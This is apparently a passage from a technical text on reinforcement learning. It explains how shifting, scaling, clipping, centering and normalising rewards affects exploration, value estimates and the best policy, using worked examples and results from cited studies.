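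Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, analysed a simple case in which a program searches for a goal. An action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, so α can be 1, and each update sets the estimate equal to its target. All estimates start at 0, every action gives a reward of −1, and the program takes the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose a robot starts in the first of four rooms and has to reach the fourth. Each of the first three rooms has a door to the next one, and the second and third also have a chute back to the first. When two estimates are equal, the robot happens to pick the chute. With γ = 1, its search goes as follows.

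| Step | Move | New estimate for that action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1 to 2 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 2 | Chute from 2 to 1 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 3 | Room 1 to 2 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 4 | Room 2 to 3 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 5 | Chute from 3 to 1 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 6 | Room 1 to 2 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| 7 | Room 2 to 3 | −1 + 0 = −1 |
| 8 | Room 3 to 4 (goal) | −1 + 0 = −1 |

An action the robot has tried has an estimate of −1 or less, and an untried one still has an estimate of 0. The robot therefore never repeats an action in a room until it has tried all the others there.

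Now suppose each step gives 0 and reaching the goal gives 1. The best policy is still to go straight through the doors, as long as γ is below 1. But every estimate stays at 0 until the robot first reaches the goal, so a chute it has taken ten times has the same estimate as a door it has never opened. If it always picks the chute in a tie, it will go back and forth between the first two rooms forever. If it picks at random, it needs 10 steps on average, which is not much worse than 8. But each extra room roughly doubles that average, and with 21 rooms it is about 1.6 million steps. With the step penalty, the robot needs at most 609 steps for 21 rooms, however it breaks ties.

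The limit of 609 steps comes from adding up the estimates. In the table, the five final estimates sum to −8, and the robot took eight steps. Each update replaces the best estimate in the current room with −1 plus the best estimate in the next room. Along the robot's route, these best estimates cancel, much as potentials do in shaping, and leave −1 per step. No estimate can fall below minus the true number of steps to the goal by that action, because the estimates start too high and the updates never lower them below the true values. The total number of steps therefore can't exceed 609, the sum of the true distances for all 39 actions.

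With n states and at most n actions in each, the same sum is at most n³. Koenig and Simmons report a worst-case bound of this order for any layout in which the agent can reach every state from every other. They also show that no method can improve on that order if it doesn't know in advance where actions lead. In a building where each room has doors to all the earlier rooms and to the next one, any such method can need (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 166,650 for 100 rooms. In other layouts, a map of the explored part helps a great deal. In one with 101 states, Q-learning can need 62,475 steps, while a version that plans its routes on a map needs at most 3,974.

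Earlier researchers had concluded that a learner without prior knowledge needs at least exponential time for such problems unless the learning method is augmented. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that penalising each action or changing the initial estimates, a much smaller change, is enough.

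### Optimistic and pessimistic starting values

Subtracting a constant from every reward can have the same effect as raising the starting estimates, because the learner responds to the difference between its estimates and the true values. Starting estimates are *optimistic* if they lie above the true values and *pessimistic* if they lie below. In a continuing problem with γ = 0.9, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers every true value by 10, so estimates that start at 0 are 10 higher relative to the true values than they were before.

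Wiewiora proved the equivalence for potential-based shaping in general. One learner receives shaped rewards and starts from some table of estimates. A second learner receives the original rewards and starts from the same table with Φ(s) added to every estimate for state s. Suppose both have the same experience. The first learner's error, the amount in square brackets in the update rule, is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

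Regrouping the terms gives

r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)],

which is the second learner's error. Both therefore change their estimates by the same amount, and the second learner's estimates stay exactly Φ(s) higher throughout.

For the two learners also to behave alike, their choices must depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state. This holds if they always take the action with the highest estimate, if they do so except for occasional random actions, or if they use the softmax rule, in which probabilities are proportional to e^(β × estimate). It does not hold if they choose actions in proportion to their estimates. Estimates of 1 and 2 then give probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and adding 10 to both makes the choice nearly even.

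A shift is the special case in which Φ is the same in every state. In an episodic problem, the equivalence also requires the terminal correction. Wiewiora warns that a potential that is too low gives the learner pessimistic estimates, and the learner may then take exponentially long to find the goal.

In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko analyze the first update. If all estimates start at Q₀, the target is r + γQ₀, so the estimate rises when r is above (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls when r is below it. With Q₀ = 0, this threshold is 0, which is why the prize robot kept repeating its bad route and the penalty robot looked for another. With Q₀ = 10 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 1, so even a reward of 0.5 lowers the estimate.

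Even a perfect potential can fail because of this. With Φ set to the best values, the best actions give 0 and all others give less, which ought to make the problem easy. Müller and Kudenko tried this in a grid of 25 by 25 squares. Learners that started at 1 or at −1 had not found a good policy after 100,000 steps. The optimistic learner had to try every action, possibly several times, and the pessimistic one kept repeating whichever bad action it happened to try first. Starting at 0 worked quickly but took a long time to become stable. The best choice was a value slightly below 0, since the first good action then rises above the untried ones and the learner sticks with it. (The paper prints this value as 0.01, but its argument requires −0.01.)

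### Experiments with shifted rewards

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table of estimates. Its first outputs are usually close to 0, and programmers can't easily set them to another value for every state, but they can easily shift the rewards. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes using a negative shift to encourage exploration and a positive one to encourage caution, instead of changing the starting values.

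The first test used ordinary Q-learning in a maze with a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere. In mazes of size 2 to 10, a negative shift made little difference. In mazes of size 15 and 20, the program with the shift learned faster than one that explored only by taking occasional random actions. Shifts also affected a deep learner in simulated robot-arm tasks, which by default give a reward of −1 until the arm succeeds and 0 when it does. Adding 1, which changes these rewards to 0 and 1, slowed learning drastically.

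The same reasoning explains a failure of *random network distillation*, a method that gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. One network is trained to match the output of a second network with fixed random weights, and the bonus is the size of its error, which shrinks for states the agent visits often. At the start of training every state is unfamiliar, so the bonus is close to 1 everywhere and acts as a positive shift. Sun and colleagues added the bonus to a Q-learning network for five navigation and driving tasks, and the network did worse than without it. When they subtracted a constant to make the bonus negative, the network did better. Constants from 1 to 2.5 worked well, but much larger ones slowed learning because the agent spent too long exploring.

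Optimistic estimates can prompt an agent to try an action for the first time, because they assign the action a high value before the agent has taken it. The agent receives a novelty bonus only after trying something new, so the bonus can't prompt that first visit.

Caution is useful when a program has to learn from a fixed set of recorded data, because if it overestimates an action that isn't in the data, it can't try the action and correct the mistake. Adding 8 to every reward raises the estimates for actions in the data and leaves the others nearer 0, so the program tends to choose actions it has seen. Sun and colleagues found that positive shifts helped two existing methods for such data and that negative shifts hurt them. The best size varied by task, with 8 working well in most, 1 in one and 50 in another. They acknowledge that there is no theory for choosing the size.

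Wiewiora's proof also doesn't apply exactly to networks, in which updating the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others. Sun and colleagues assume that estimates for very unfamiliar states stay near 0. Müller and Kudenko point out that such estimates can change at any time during training, so a shift can at best set them approximately.

### Shifts that also change the objective

Sun and colleagues assume that adding a constant never changes the best policy, but Müller and Kudenko object that this assumption leaves out the terminal correction. Some of the reported effects may therefore come from giving the agent a different objective.

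In the maze, a negative shift adds an incentive to reach the exit quickly, which is already the best policy, so the faster learning is good evidence about exploration. The novelty bonus is harder to interpret because, while it remains positive, the agent receives it for every step before the goal. An agent that delays may therefore be correctly maximizing its reward.

In the simulated Humanoid robot task, good policies earn about 5 per step, and an episode usually ends if the robot falls. Sun and colleagues report that shifting the reward by −5 improved the final score by 60%, while shifting it by +5 slowed learning and lowered the score. But the −5 shift also removes most of the reward for staying upright, and the +5 shift doubles it. An agent that loses less reward by falling may learn to walk rather than stand still, regardless of its initial value estimates.

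Their test with HalfCheetah, a two-legged simulated robot, doesn't have this problem because the standard version never ends an episode early. The robot received 1 for each step on which it moved forward fast enough and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward made it learn faster, and adding 0.5 made it learn more slowly. Since all episodes were the same length, the shift couldn't have changed which policy was best, so this result is cleaner evidence for the effect of optimism than the larger gain in Humanoid.

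Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, applied reward shifts to an agent that controls a genetic algorithm. The algorithm searches for a hidden string of bits and receives only the number of correct bits in each guess. At each iteration, the agent picks a population size λ, and the iteration uses about 2λ guesses. The agent's reward is the number of correct bits gained minus the number of guesses used. The table shows the average number of guesses per bit under the best policies from training, so lower is better.

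| Shift | γ | 50 bits | 100 bits | 200 bits | 300 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 0.99 | 5.65 | 6.79 | 7.89 | 8.55 |
| None | 0.99 | 5.43 | 6.44 | 7.05 | 8.62 |
| −1 | 0.99 | 4.99 | 5.68 | 6.58 | 7.04 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 5.00 | 5.52 | 5.67 | 6.12 |
| Adaptive, negative | 0.99 | 4.92 | 5.44 | 5.72 | 5.99 |
| None | 1 | 4.93 | 5.50 | 5.86 | 6.03 |
| Adaptive, negative | 1 | 5.04 | 5.63 | 5.90 | 6.28 |
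| Near-optimal policy | – | 4.93 | 5.31 | 5.61 | 5.75 |

The program calculates the adaptive shift from the rewards in its first 10,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, negative shifts helped at every size. Positive shifts hurt at the three smaller sizes and made almost no difference at 300 bits, where the unshifted agent already performed badly.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to exploration, and the agent's policy did change more during training with a negative shift. But an episode ends when the algorithm finds the string or reaches a cutoff, so the shift also changes the objective. An iteration with λ = 8 uses about eight times as many guesses as one with λ = 1, and without a shift its penalty is larger by the same factor. With a shift of −5, the penalties are 21 and 7, so the larger is only three times the smaller. The shift thus favours fewer, larger iterations, which discourages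 the unshifted agent's typical mistake of choosing λ = 1 everywhere.

Discounting probably caused much of that mistake. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 2 per step adds up to at most 200 even if the search never ends, which gives the agent little reason to finish. At γ = 1, the return is the total number of bits gained minus the total number of guesses, and an agent without any shift did nearly as well as the best shifted agents. Adding the adaptive shift at γ = 1 made the results worse. Zeros were also probably not too pessimistic, since the unshifted rewards were negative on average. The shift was still useful, because training with it at γ = 0.99 found good policies sooner and kept them more reliably than training without it at γ = 1.

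Müller and Kudenko kept the terminal potential at 0 in their experiments, which protects the objective, and they reached a different recommendation. Optimism is most valuable to a learner that has nothing else to guide its search, but their learners already had a potential, so general optimism was a distraction. They shifted the potential to make an ordinary step neutral on the first update. Then only differences in potential would attract or repel the learner. In the Mountain Car task, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and receives −1 per step, the best shift was +1, which cancels the penalty and the optimism it creates. In pole balancing, with +1 per step, shifts of 0 or below helped and positive shifts made the learner fail.

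The terminal correction could reward the agent for running out of time. In a grid with −1 per step and γ = 0.95, cancelling the penalty lowers the potential of every ordinary state by 20. Entering an ending, where the potential is 0, then brings a bonus of about 20. The program counted its limit of 250 steps as an ending, so the agent could also receive this bonus in whatever square it reached when time ran out. In some runs the agent learned the task very quickly, but in others it kept returning to such a square and never learned the task.

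### The cost of a large offset

A shift affects learning even after the agent has tried every action. If the average reward is 10 and γ = 0.99, every value includes a constant 10/0.01 = 1000 that doesn't depend on the state or action. The differences that matter for choosing actions may be only a few units.

Suppose two actions have true values of 1003 and 1000, the estimates start at 0, and, for simplicity, each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its true value. If the agent has tried the better action 10 times and the worse one 20 times, the estimates are about 653 and 878. The worse action looks far better only because the agent has tried it more often. An estimate needs 56 updates before its error is smaller than 3. Q-learning is even slower because its targets include other estimates that also start at 0.

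*Reward Centering*, by Naik and colleagues, separates the two parts with a formula that goes back to work by the mathematician David Blackwell in 1962:

value of s = r̄/(1 − γ) + differential value of s + error.

Here r̄ is the average reward per step under the policy. The *differential value* measures how much more reward than average the agent collects when it starts from s. The error goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. In their example, the agent cycles through three states, A, B and C. The step from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the others give 0, so the average is 1. With γ = 0.8, the values are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. With γ = 0.99, they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Subtracting the common 100 from these leaves 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

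### Learning the average and subtracting it

*Reward centering* subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward, so the values never contain the large constant. The simplest estimate is a running average of past rewards. This estimate works when the agent follows the policy it is evaluating, but Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy while often following a different one. If the estimate of the average is wrong by k, an offset of k/(1 − γ) remains in every value.

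Naik and colleagues give an example with seven states in a row. The policy under evaluation moves left or right with equal probability and earns 0.25 per step on average. The agent collects its data by moving right 70% of the time, which earns about 0.5 per step. At γ = 0.99, using 0.5 instead of 0.25 as the average reward puts every value off by 25.

Their preferred method uses the error from the value update instead:

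δ = r − r̄ + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

r̄ ← r̄ + ηαδ

The factor η sets how fast the estimate of the average, r̄, changes compared with the values. If rewards keep exceeding what the current estimates imply, δ is positive on average and r̄ rises. Because every step helps correct the single number r̄, the program can learn the common part once instead of separately for every action in every state.

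This was tested on a queueing problem in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 for a limited number of servers. The table gives the typical size of the learned values.

| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without centering | 4.8 | 26.6 | 268 | 1434 |
| With centering | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The learner's performance declined when γ was close to 1, but only without centering. The table suggests that this happened because its values were still too low when training stopped. A value of 268 at γ = 0.99 corresponds to an average reward of about 2.7, so the values at γ = 0.999 should be near 2,700, but they had reached only about half of that.

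Naik and colleagues then added −8, −4, 4 or 8 to all the rewards. The ordinary learner behaved very differently in each version, while the centered learner behaved much the same. The problem is continuing, so none of these shifts changed the best policy, and the differences must have come from learning. However, centering adds some noise because the estimate of the average keeps changing. In the seven-state problem, simple centering learned faster than no centering but ended with slightly larger errors.

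Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, extended the tests to five deep learning methods and 21 tasks based on simulated robots and Atari games. They removed time limits and, when a robot fell or a game was lost, treated the restart as an ordinary step with a penalty. Adding a constant therefore changed the reward at every step equally and couldn't change the best policy. All five methods still did poorly when the rewards had a large common offset or γ was very close to 1.

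Centering with δ improved performance in many tasks, left it unchanged in others and removed the sensitivity to offsets. Performance still declined as γ approached 1, though much less sharply than without centering, so the result from the smaller queueing problem doesn't fully carry over. Simple running averages also helped, even in methods that learn about one policy while following another. Wan and colleagues found this surprising because in theory running averages give the wrong average in those methods. Presumably they still help because even a rough estimate removes most of a large offset.

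### Centering when episodes end

Simple centering can hide the differences between policies in an episodic problem. If every step gives −1 until the agent reaches a goal, the average reward is −1. Subtracting it makes every reward 0, so all policies look equally good. De Asis and colleagues avoid this by adding the terminal correction to the centering updates.

That correction assumes that the subtracted amount, b, is fixed, but the program keeps changing it. To show that the method is still sound, De Asis and colleagues treat b as a unit that adds the same number to every value the program estimates. With suitable step sizes, learning this unit along with the other weights gives exactly the same updates as centering, so existing proofs of convergence for linear methods apply. The final layer of an ordinary Q-learning network has a separate constant for each action. These constants don't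 replace the shared unit, because the network has to learn the part common to all the values once per action.

In episodic problems, the learned b tends towards a per-step average over the states that the agent visits before the end. This differs from the usual long-run average reward, which includes the zeros after an ending and is therefore 0 for every policy that finishes. De Asis and colleagues report that centering can speed up learning in these problems for several methods, including those that use each experience once and then discard it.

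Centering may still remove optimism that the learner needs. In the problem with −1 per step, take γ = 0.9 and suppose b has settled at −1. An ordinary step then gives −1 + 1 = 0, and the last step, where the correction is 1/(1 − γ) = 10, gives −1 + 10 = 9. The best policy is unchanged, but the learner now gets zero reward until it reaches the goal, which is what made the robot in the 21 rooms wander for over a million steps. The closer b is to −1 before the learner first reaches the goal, the less the values of tried actions fall below those of untried ones.

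## How multiplying, clipping or ranking rewards changes learning

Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy the same, whether or not episodes can end. It also makes no difference to a learner that keeps its Q-values in a table, if the estimates start at 0, because every estimate is then ten times larger and their order stays the same. It does affect learning with neural networks, and researchers have invented many methods for bringing rewards to a convenient size, some of which change the task.

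### A tenfold reward in a neural network

A neural network calculates its estimate by multiplying inputs by adjustable weights in several layers. To train it, a program changes each weight in proportion to the error (the target minus the estimate) times that weight's effect on the estimate. Apart from its sign, this product is the weight's *gradient*. A weight's effect depends on the sizes of weights in other layers, so larger errors and larger weights reinforce each other.

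An example with two weights shows this. Suppose the estimate is w₁ × w₂, both weights start at 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each update adds 0.1 × error × w₂ to w₁ and 0.1 × error × w₁ to w₂. The table gives the estimates when the correct value is 5, and for the same problem with all rewards divided or multiplied by 10.

| Updates | Correct value 0.5 | Correct value 5 | Correct value 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
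| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.96 | 34.8 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 3.33 | 221 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 4.54 | 57,000 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 4.97 | 1.9 trillion |

When the estimate is close to the correct value y, each update at a learning rate of 0.1 removes a fraction of about 2 × 0.1 × y of the remaining error. That is 10% for y = 0.5 and all of it for y = 5. For y = 50, the update is ten times the error, so it overshoots and leaves an error about nine times as large in the opposite direction. A learning rate of 0.01 would fix this, which is why practitioners talk about reward scale and step size almost interchangeably.

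But no single rate suits every task. In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) found that the average loss (the squared error that training reduces) can differ by ten orders of magnitude across 57 Atari games. It can also change greatly within a game as the player improves.

Small rewards also cause a problem in Q-learning, because the target includes the network's own estimate for the next state. If a new network's random estimates vary by about 0.1 while the rewards are about 0.001, the early targets are almost entirely noise.

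### What Adam cancels

Most deep learning programs don't use the gradient directly. The popular optimiser Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and s for its square, and changes the weight by

learning rate × m / (√s + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient grows tenfold, m and √s both grow tenfold and the step stays the same. Schaul and colleagues found that their Atari agent handled very different reward scales mainly thanks to Adam. When they replaced it with plain gradient descent, the agent played about as well as chance at every learning rate they tried.

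Adam leaves several effects of scale in place, one of which comes from ε. With ε = 0.001, a steady gradient of 0.01 gives 91% of the full step, but a gradient of 0.0001 gives only 9%. Using the same ε, Schaul and colleagues observed that losses above about 1 all led to updates of similar size, while smaller losses led to smaller updates.

Larger values also take longer to reach. In the two-weight example, each weight has to grow from 1 to 2.24 for a value of 5, and to 7.07 for a value of 50. At a learning rate of 0.001, Adam moves a weight by roughly 0.001 per update, so the first takes about 1,200 updates and the second about 6,100.

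Adam also cannot balance several objectives that share a network. If one objective contributes a gradient of 10 to a shared weight and another contributes 0.1, Adam rescales their sum, so the second still supplies only about 1% of the total. Multiplying only the second objective's rewards by 100 would make the two gradients equal.

### Entropy bonuses make the scale part of the task

So far, scaling has affected only how well a program learns. With an *entropy bonus* it also changes what the program should learn. Entropy measures how random a policy's choices are. It is 0 if the agent always takes the same action, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it tosses a fair coin between two. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, trained agents to maximise the expected sum of

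reward + temperature × entropy,

which encourages them to keep exploring and to keep several good options open. The *temperature* sets how much reward the agent should give up for the sake of randomness.

Suppose a robot chooses once between actions worth 1 and 0, and its goal is to maximize expected reward plus entropy at a temperature of 1. Always taking the better action gives a total of 1. Taking it with probability 0.73 gives 0.73 in reward and 0.58 in entropy, for the highest possible total of 1.31. In general, the best probabilities are proportional to e^(Q-value / temperature). If the rewards are ten times larger and the temperature stays at 1, the robot should choose the worse action about once in 22,000 tries instead of about once in four.

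As Haarnoja and colleagues point out, dividing the rewards by the temperature and then setting the temperature to 1 leaves the problem unchanged. Only the ratio of the two matters, so a designer who rescales the rewards has to rescale the temperature as well to keep the same best policy. (The bonus is also a reward per step. In an episodic problem, an agent with a fixed set of actions therefore has some incentive to prolong the episode, much like the survival bonuses of imitation learning.)

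A suitable temperature is hard to guess in advance, so a later version of soft actor-critic adjusts it automatically. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the designer sets a target entropy, and the program raises the temperature when the policy is less random than the target and lowers it when the policy is more random. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, the temperature should settle ten times higher and the policy should end up the same. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), which uses the method to steady an underwater vehicle, concludes that the reward scale no longer needs tuning. Automatic adjustment is now so common that *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) includes it in the "vanilla" algorithm.

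That conclusion is right about the final balance between reward and randomness, but the temperature takes time to adjust, and the network that estimates values still has to learn numbers ten times as large. The designer still has to decide how random the policy should be, by choosing an entropy instead of a temperature.

### Tests at different reward scales

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of reward scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, a study of why results in the field were hard to reproduce. They used DDPG, a method in which one network estimates Q-values and a second learns to choose actions with high estimates. Several earlier papers using DDPG had multiplied their rewards by 0.1, often without much explanation. On the simulated HalfCheetah robot, DDPG failed to learn with multipliers below 0.01, while multipliers of 1 and 10 often worked well.

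The best multiplier differed between robots and depended on whether the networks used layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. The effect of layer normalisation supports the view that the problem lies in the networks rather than in the task. Henderson and colleagues ran only five trials per setting, and they showed that two groups of five trials with identical settings can differ significantly by chance, so the ranking of nearby multipliers is unreliable. The complete failures at very small scales are more convincing.

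Two years later, Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) made reward scale a standard test in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*. The test takes five simple tasks, including pole balancing and recognising handwritten digits, and multiplies their rewards by 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, with four runs at each level. DQN, the Q-learning network that DeepMind developed for Atari games, did quite well. Osband and colleagues then ran DQN with three optimisers, Adam, RMSProp and plain gradient descent, after tuning each one's learning rate on the unscaled tasks. Plain gradient descent did particularly badly on the scale test, as one would expect if Adam and RMSProp were compensating for most of the change in reward scale.

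More recent results are mixed. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) compared A2C with Disco103. A2C is a standard method from 2016 that learns a policy and its values together, and Disco103 is an update rule found by a computer search in 2025. The table shows how much of its original reward each method kept when the rewards in simplified versions of two Atari games were multiplied, after undoing the multiplication.

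| Game and method | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 1 | × 10 | × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, A2C | 77% | 102% | 100% | 98% | 92% |
| Breakout, Disco103 | 101% | 101% | 100% | 105% | 102% |
| Freeway, A2C | 0.3% | 0.6% | 100% | over 80% | 70% |
| Freeway, Disco103 | 17% | 15% | 100% | 116% | 146% |

Both methods worked adequately in Breakout but did poorly with small rewards in Freeway. The Disco103 figures of 17% and 15% are very uncertain, with intervals from below 1% to 81% and from below 1% to 70%, respectively.

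In Catch, a game in which a paddle catches a falling ball, a score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play. A2C scored 0.99 with the original rewards, 0.008 when Luo multiplied them by 0.001, and 0.002 when he multiplied them by 1000. The entropy bonus alone could explain the failure at 0.001. Catching the ball gives 1 and missing it gives −1, so the difference after scaling is 0.002, while A2C's temperature was fixed at 0.01. At that temperature, no action should be more than e^0.2 (about 1.22) times as likely as another, so a nearly random policy was close to the best one for A2C's objective.

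In one experiment, Disco103 scored at least 0.8 in Catch at every reward scale from 0.001 to 1000. In a second experiment, with the same number of runs and updates but different hardware, its average score at 0.001 was only 0.68. Disco103 carries a memory from one update to the next, and when Luo reset this memory to zero each time, the method worked only at scales from 1 to 1000. The memory seems to help it learn from small rewards. The games tested were small, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

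### Clipping

The simplest remedy is to clip rewards before the learner receives them. The original DQN agent replaced every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1, which let its developers use one learning rate for all the Atari games.

Clipping can make different rewards equal, so it doesn't always preserve their order. In Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost 200. If the player can either eat two pellets or catch one ghost, the ghost is better by 200 to 20. After rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, each pellet and the ghost are worth 1, so the pellets are better by 2 to 1. An agent that learns the clipped task perfectly will therefore choose the pellets. Clipping also doesn't help when rewards are too small, since a reward of 0.001 is already within the range and stays the same.

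Schaul and colleagues report that clipping makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve. Yet in their comparison of methods for handling scale, clipping gave the highest mean score over the 57 games. They suggest that many Atari games are designed so that collecting as many rewards as possible, regardless of size, is a good way to play. In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent trained on clipped rewards could even score more actual points than one trained on unclipped rewards. Changing the rewards can therefore lead to a better policy if it makes the task easier to learn and happens to suit the game.

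### Rescaling the targets or the errors

*Pop-Art*, which Hado van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2016, rescales the network's learning targets and leaves the rewards unchanged. The program keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets. The network learns to predict the normalised target, (target − μ)/σ, and the program converts its output back to the original scale as σ × output + μ.

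Because μ and σ change during training, the same network output can give different estimates. Suppose μ = 0 and σ = 1, and the network outputs 5 for some state, so the estimate is 5. If μ and σ both rise to 10, the same output would give an estimate of 10 × 5 + 10 = 60, although the network has learned nothing new about this state. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the weights of the last layer at the same time, so that the output becomes −0.5 and the estimate is still 10 × (−0.5) + 10 = 5.

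In Luo's Catch experiment, adding Pop-Art to A2C raised the score from 0.002 to 0.996 at a reward scale of 1000, but the score at a scale of 0.001 stayed near zero. If the entropy bonus caused the low-scale failure, Pop-Art could help only if it also enlarged the signal that trains the policy, and implementations differ on whether they do this.

Schaul and colleagues' *return-based scaling* divides each error by a number σ, calculated from

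σ² = variance of the rewards + (variance of γ) × (average squared return).

The discount factor γ has a variance here because it is set to 0 on the last step of an episode. Suppose every episode lasts ten steps with a reward of 1 each, and γ = 1 until the last step. The rewards have no variance, so a program that divided by their standard deviation would divide by zero. But the returns run from 10 down to 1, with an average square of 38.5, and the variance of γ is 0.09, so σ = √(0.09 × 38.5) ≈ 1.86. Multiplying the rewards by 10 gives σ ≈ 18.6 and leaves the scaled errors unchanged. The estimates stay in the original units, and the best policy doesn't change because the program divides all errors by the same number.

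For an agent that learned a single set of values, return-based scaling made no meaningful difference on Atari, probably because Adam and years of tuning had already dealt with the problem. It helped a great deal when one network learned ten sets of values at once, one for each combination of five discount factors with clipped or unclipped rewards, because Adam can't balance the competing gradients. Pop-Art did almost as well on some measures but was far behind in median score. The comparison is weakened because Schaul and colleagues ran each game only once and did not tune Pop-Art's settings.

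Adapting quickly to recent targets hurt Pop-Art in the game Asterix. The score counter returns to zero when it reaches a million, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000. Pop-Art's running averages jumped after each reset, and the agent's play repeatedly collapsed. Return-based scaling calculates σ from everything the agent has experienced, so σ remained stable.

Dividing by the size of recent errors goes wrong as learning succeeds, because the errors shrink and the program divides by ever smaller numbers, which magnifies the remaining noise. In a toy problem where the correct weights were all zero, Schaul and colleagues saw the error repeatedly jump a thousandfold.

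### Compressing large values

Another group of methods compresses large values and leaves small ones nearly alone. Disco103 and several Atari agents use

f(x) = ±(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x,

with the sign of x. It turns 99 into about 9.1 and 9,999 into about 109. The program applies f to the target, trains the network on the result, and reverses f when it needs the estimate. It does not apply f to the rewards, which would change the task in the same way as squaring them.

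When nothing is random, reversing f recovers the right value exactly. If outcomes are random, the network learns the average of the compressed targets, and reversing f on that average does not give the average of the original targets. Suppose an action gives 0 or 99 with equal probability. Without the small second term, the compressed values are 0 and 9, their average is 4.5, and reversing f gives 5.5² − 1 = 29.25, although the true average is 49.5. The agent would therefore prefer a guaranteed 40 to this action. The compression has made it risk-averse, as if its designer had applied a square root to the returns.

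DreamerV3, a program that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, uses a stronger compression called *symlog*, with ln(|x| + 1) in place of the square root. Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced DreamerV3 in 2023 and used the same settings for a wide range of tasks. In its later version, the network outputs probabilities for a list of fixed values instead of a single value. The fixed values are close together near 0 and increasingly far apart away from it. The estimate is the probability-weighted average of these uncompressed values, which avoids the bias caused by reversing the compression after averaging.

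Disco103 also outputs probabilities for 601 values, evenly spaced on the compressed scale. It represents a target by dividing a probability of 1 between the two values on either side of it. For example, a target of 1 compresses to 0.415, which becomes a probability of 0.585 for the listed value 0 and 0.415 for the listed value 1. Luo shows that this protects the network from large numbers because the gradient for each output is proportional to the predicted probability minus the target probability, which is always between −1 and 1. A larger reward changes which outputs should rise but has no direct effect on the size of the update.

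DreamerV3 scales returns separately for the policy because its entropy bonus has a fixed temperature. It keeps a running average of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns, and divides the returns by this average if it is above 1. Returns with a range of 5 therefore lead to the same balance between reward and randomness as returns with a range of 50. If the range is below 1, DreamerV3 leaves the returns unchanged to avoid magnifying noise when the agent has found little reward, so a tenfold increase in the range from 0.05 to 0.5 still changes the best policy.

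### Standardising returns

Many methods that learn a policy directly *standardise* their returns by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), a study of agents that can pay each other to cooperate, presents a proof that ordinary policy learning with standardised returns gives the same updates after any scaling or shift of the rewards. The claim about scaling holds generally. For shifts, the proof adds the same constant to every return, which is right only if every return covers the same number of steps. If an episode has two steps with rewards of 0, the returns from the first and second steps are both 0, but adding 1 to each reward makes them 2 and 1, and standardising cannot make them equal again.

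*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that standardises *advantages*, meaning how much better actions turned out than the program predicted. This changes the direction of the update as well as its size, though it often improves training. The mean and standard deviation of a small batch are also noisy, which is one reason large batches tend to train more stably. Standardising also discards the size of the differences between returns, so returns of 5.000 and 5.001 become −1 and 1, and so do returns of 0 and 10. This loss matters a good deal for language models, whose developers standardise within groups of answers to the same prompt.

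Running averages over many batches are less noisy but can be out of date. *K-Score* (2026) points out that the distribution of returns changes whenever the policy does, so an average over past batches reflects a policy the agent no longer follows. The paper instead uses a Kalman filter, a statistical method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, and treats each return as a measurement.

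Normalisation can also impair learning. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trained agents to gain influence over their own future, using rewards that the program calculates itself. Normalising these rewards made little difference in tasks with continuous movement. But in Craftax-Classic, a survival game with discrete actions, normalising them throughout training significantly reduced the influence agents learned to achieve, and a gradual schedule worked much better. Designers therefore still have to check whether a standard normalisation suits their task.

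### Keeping only the ranks

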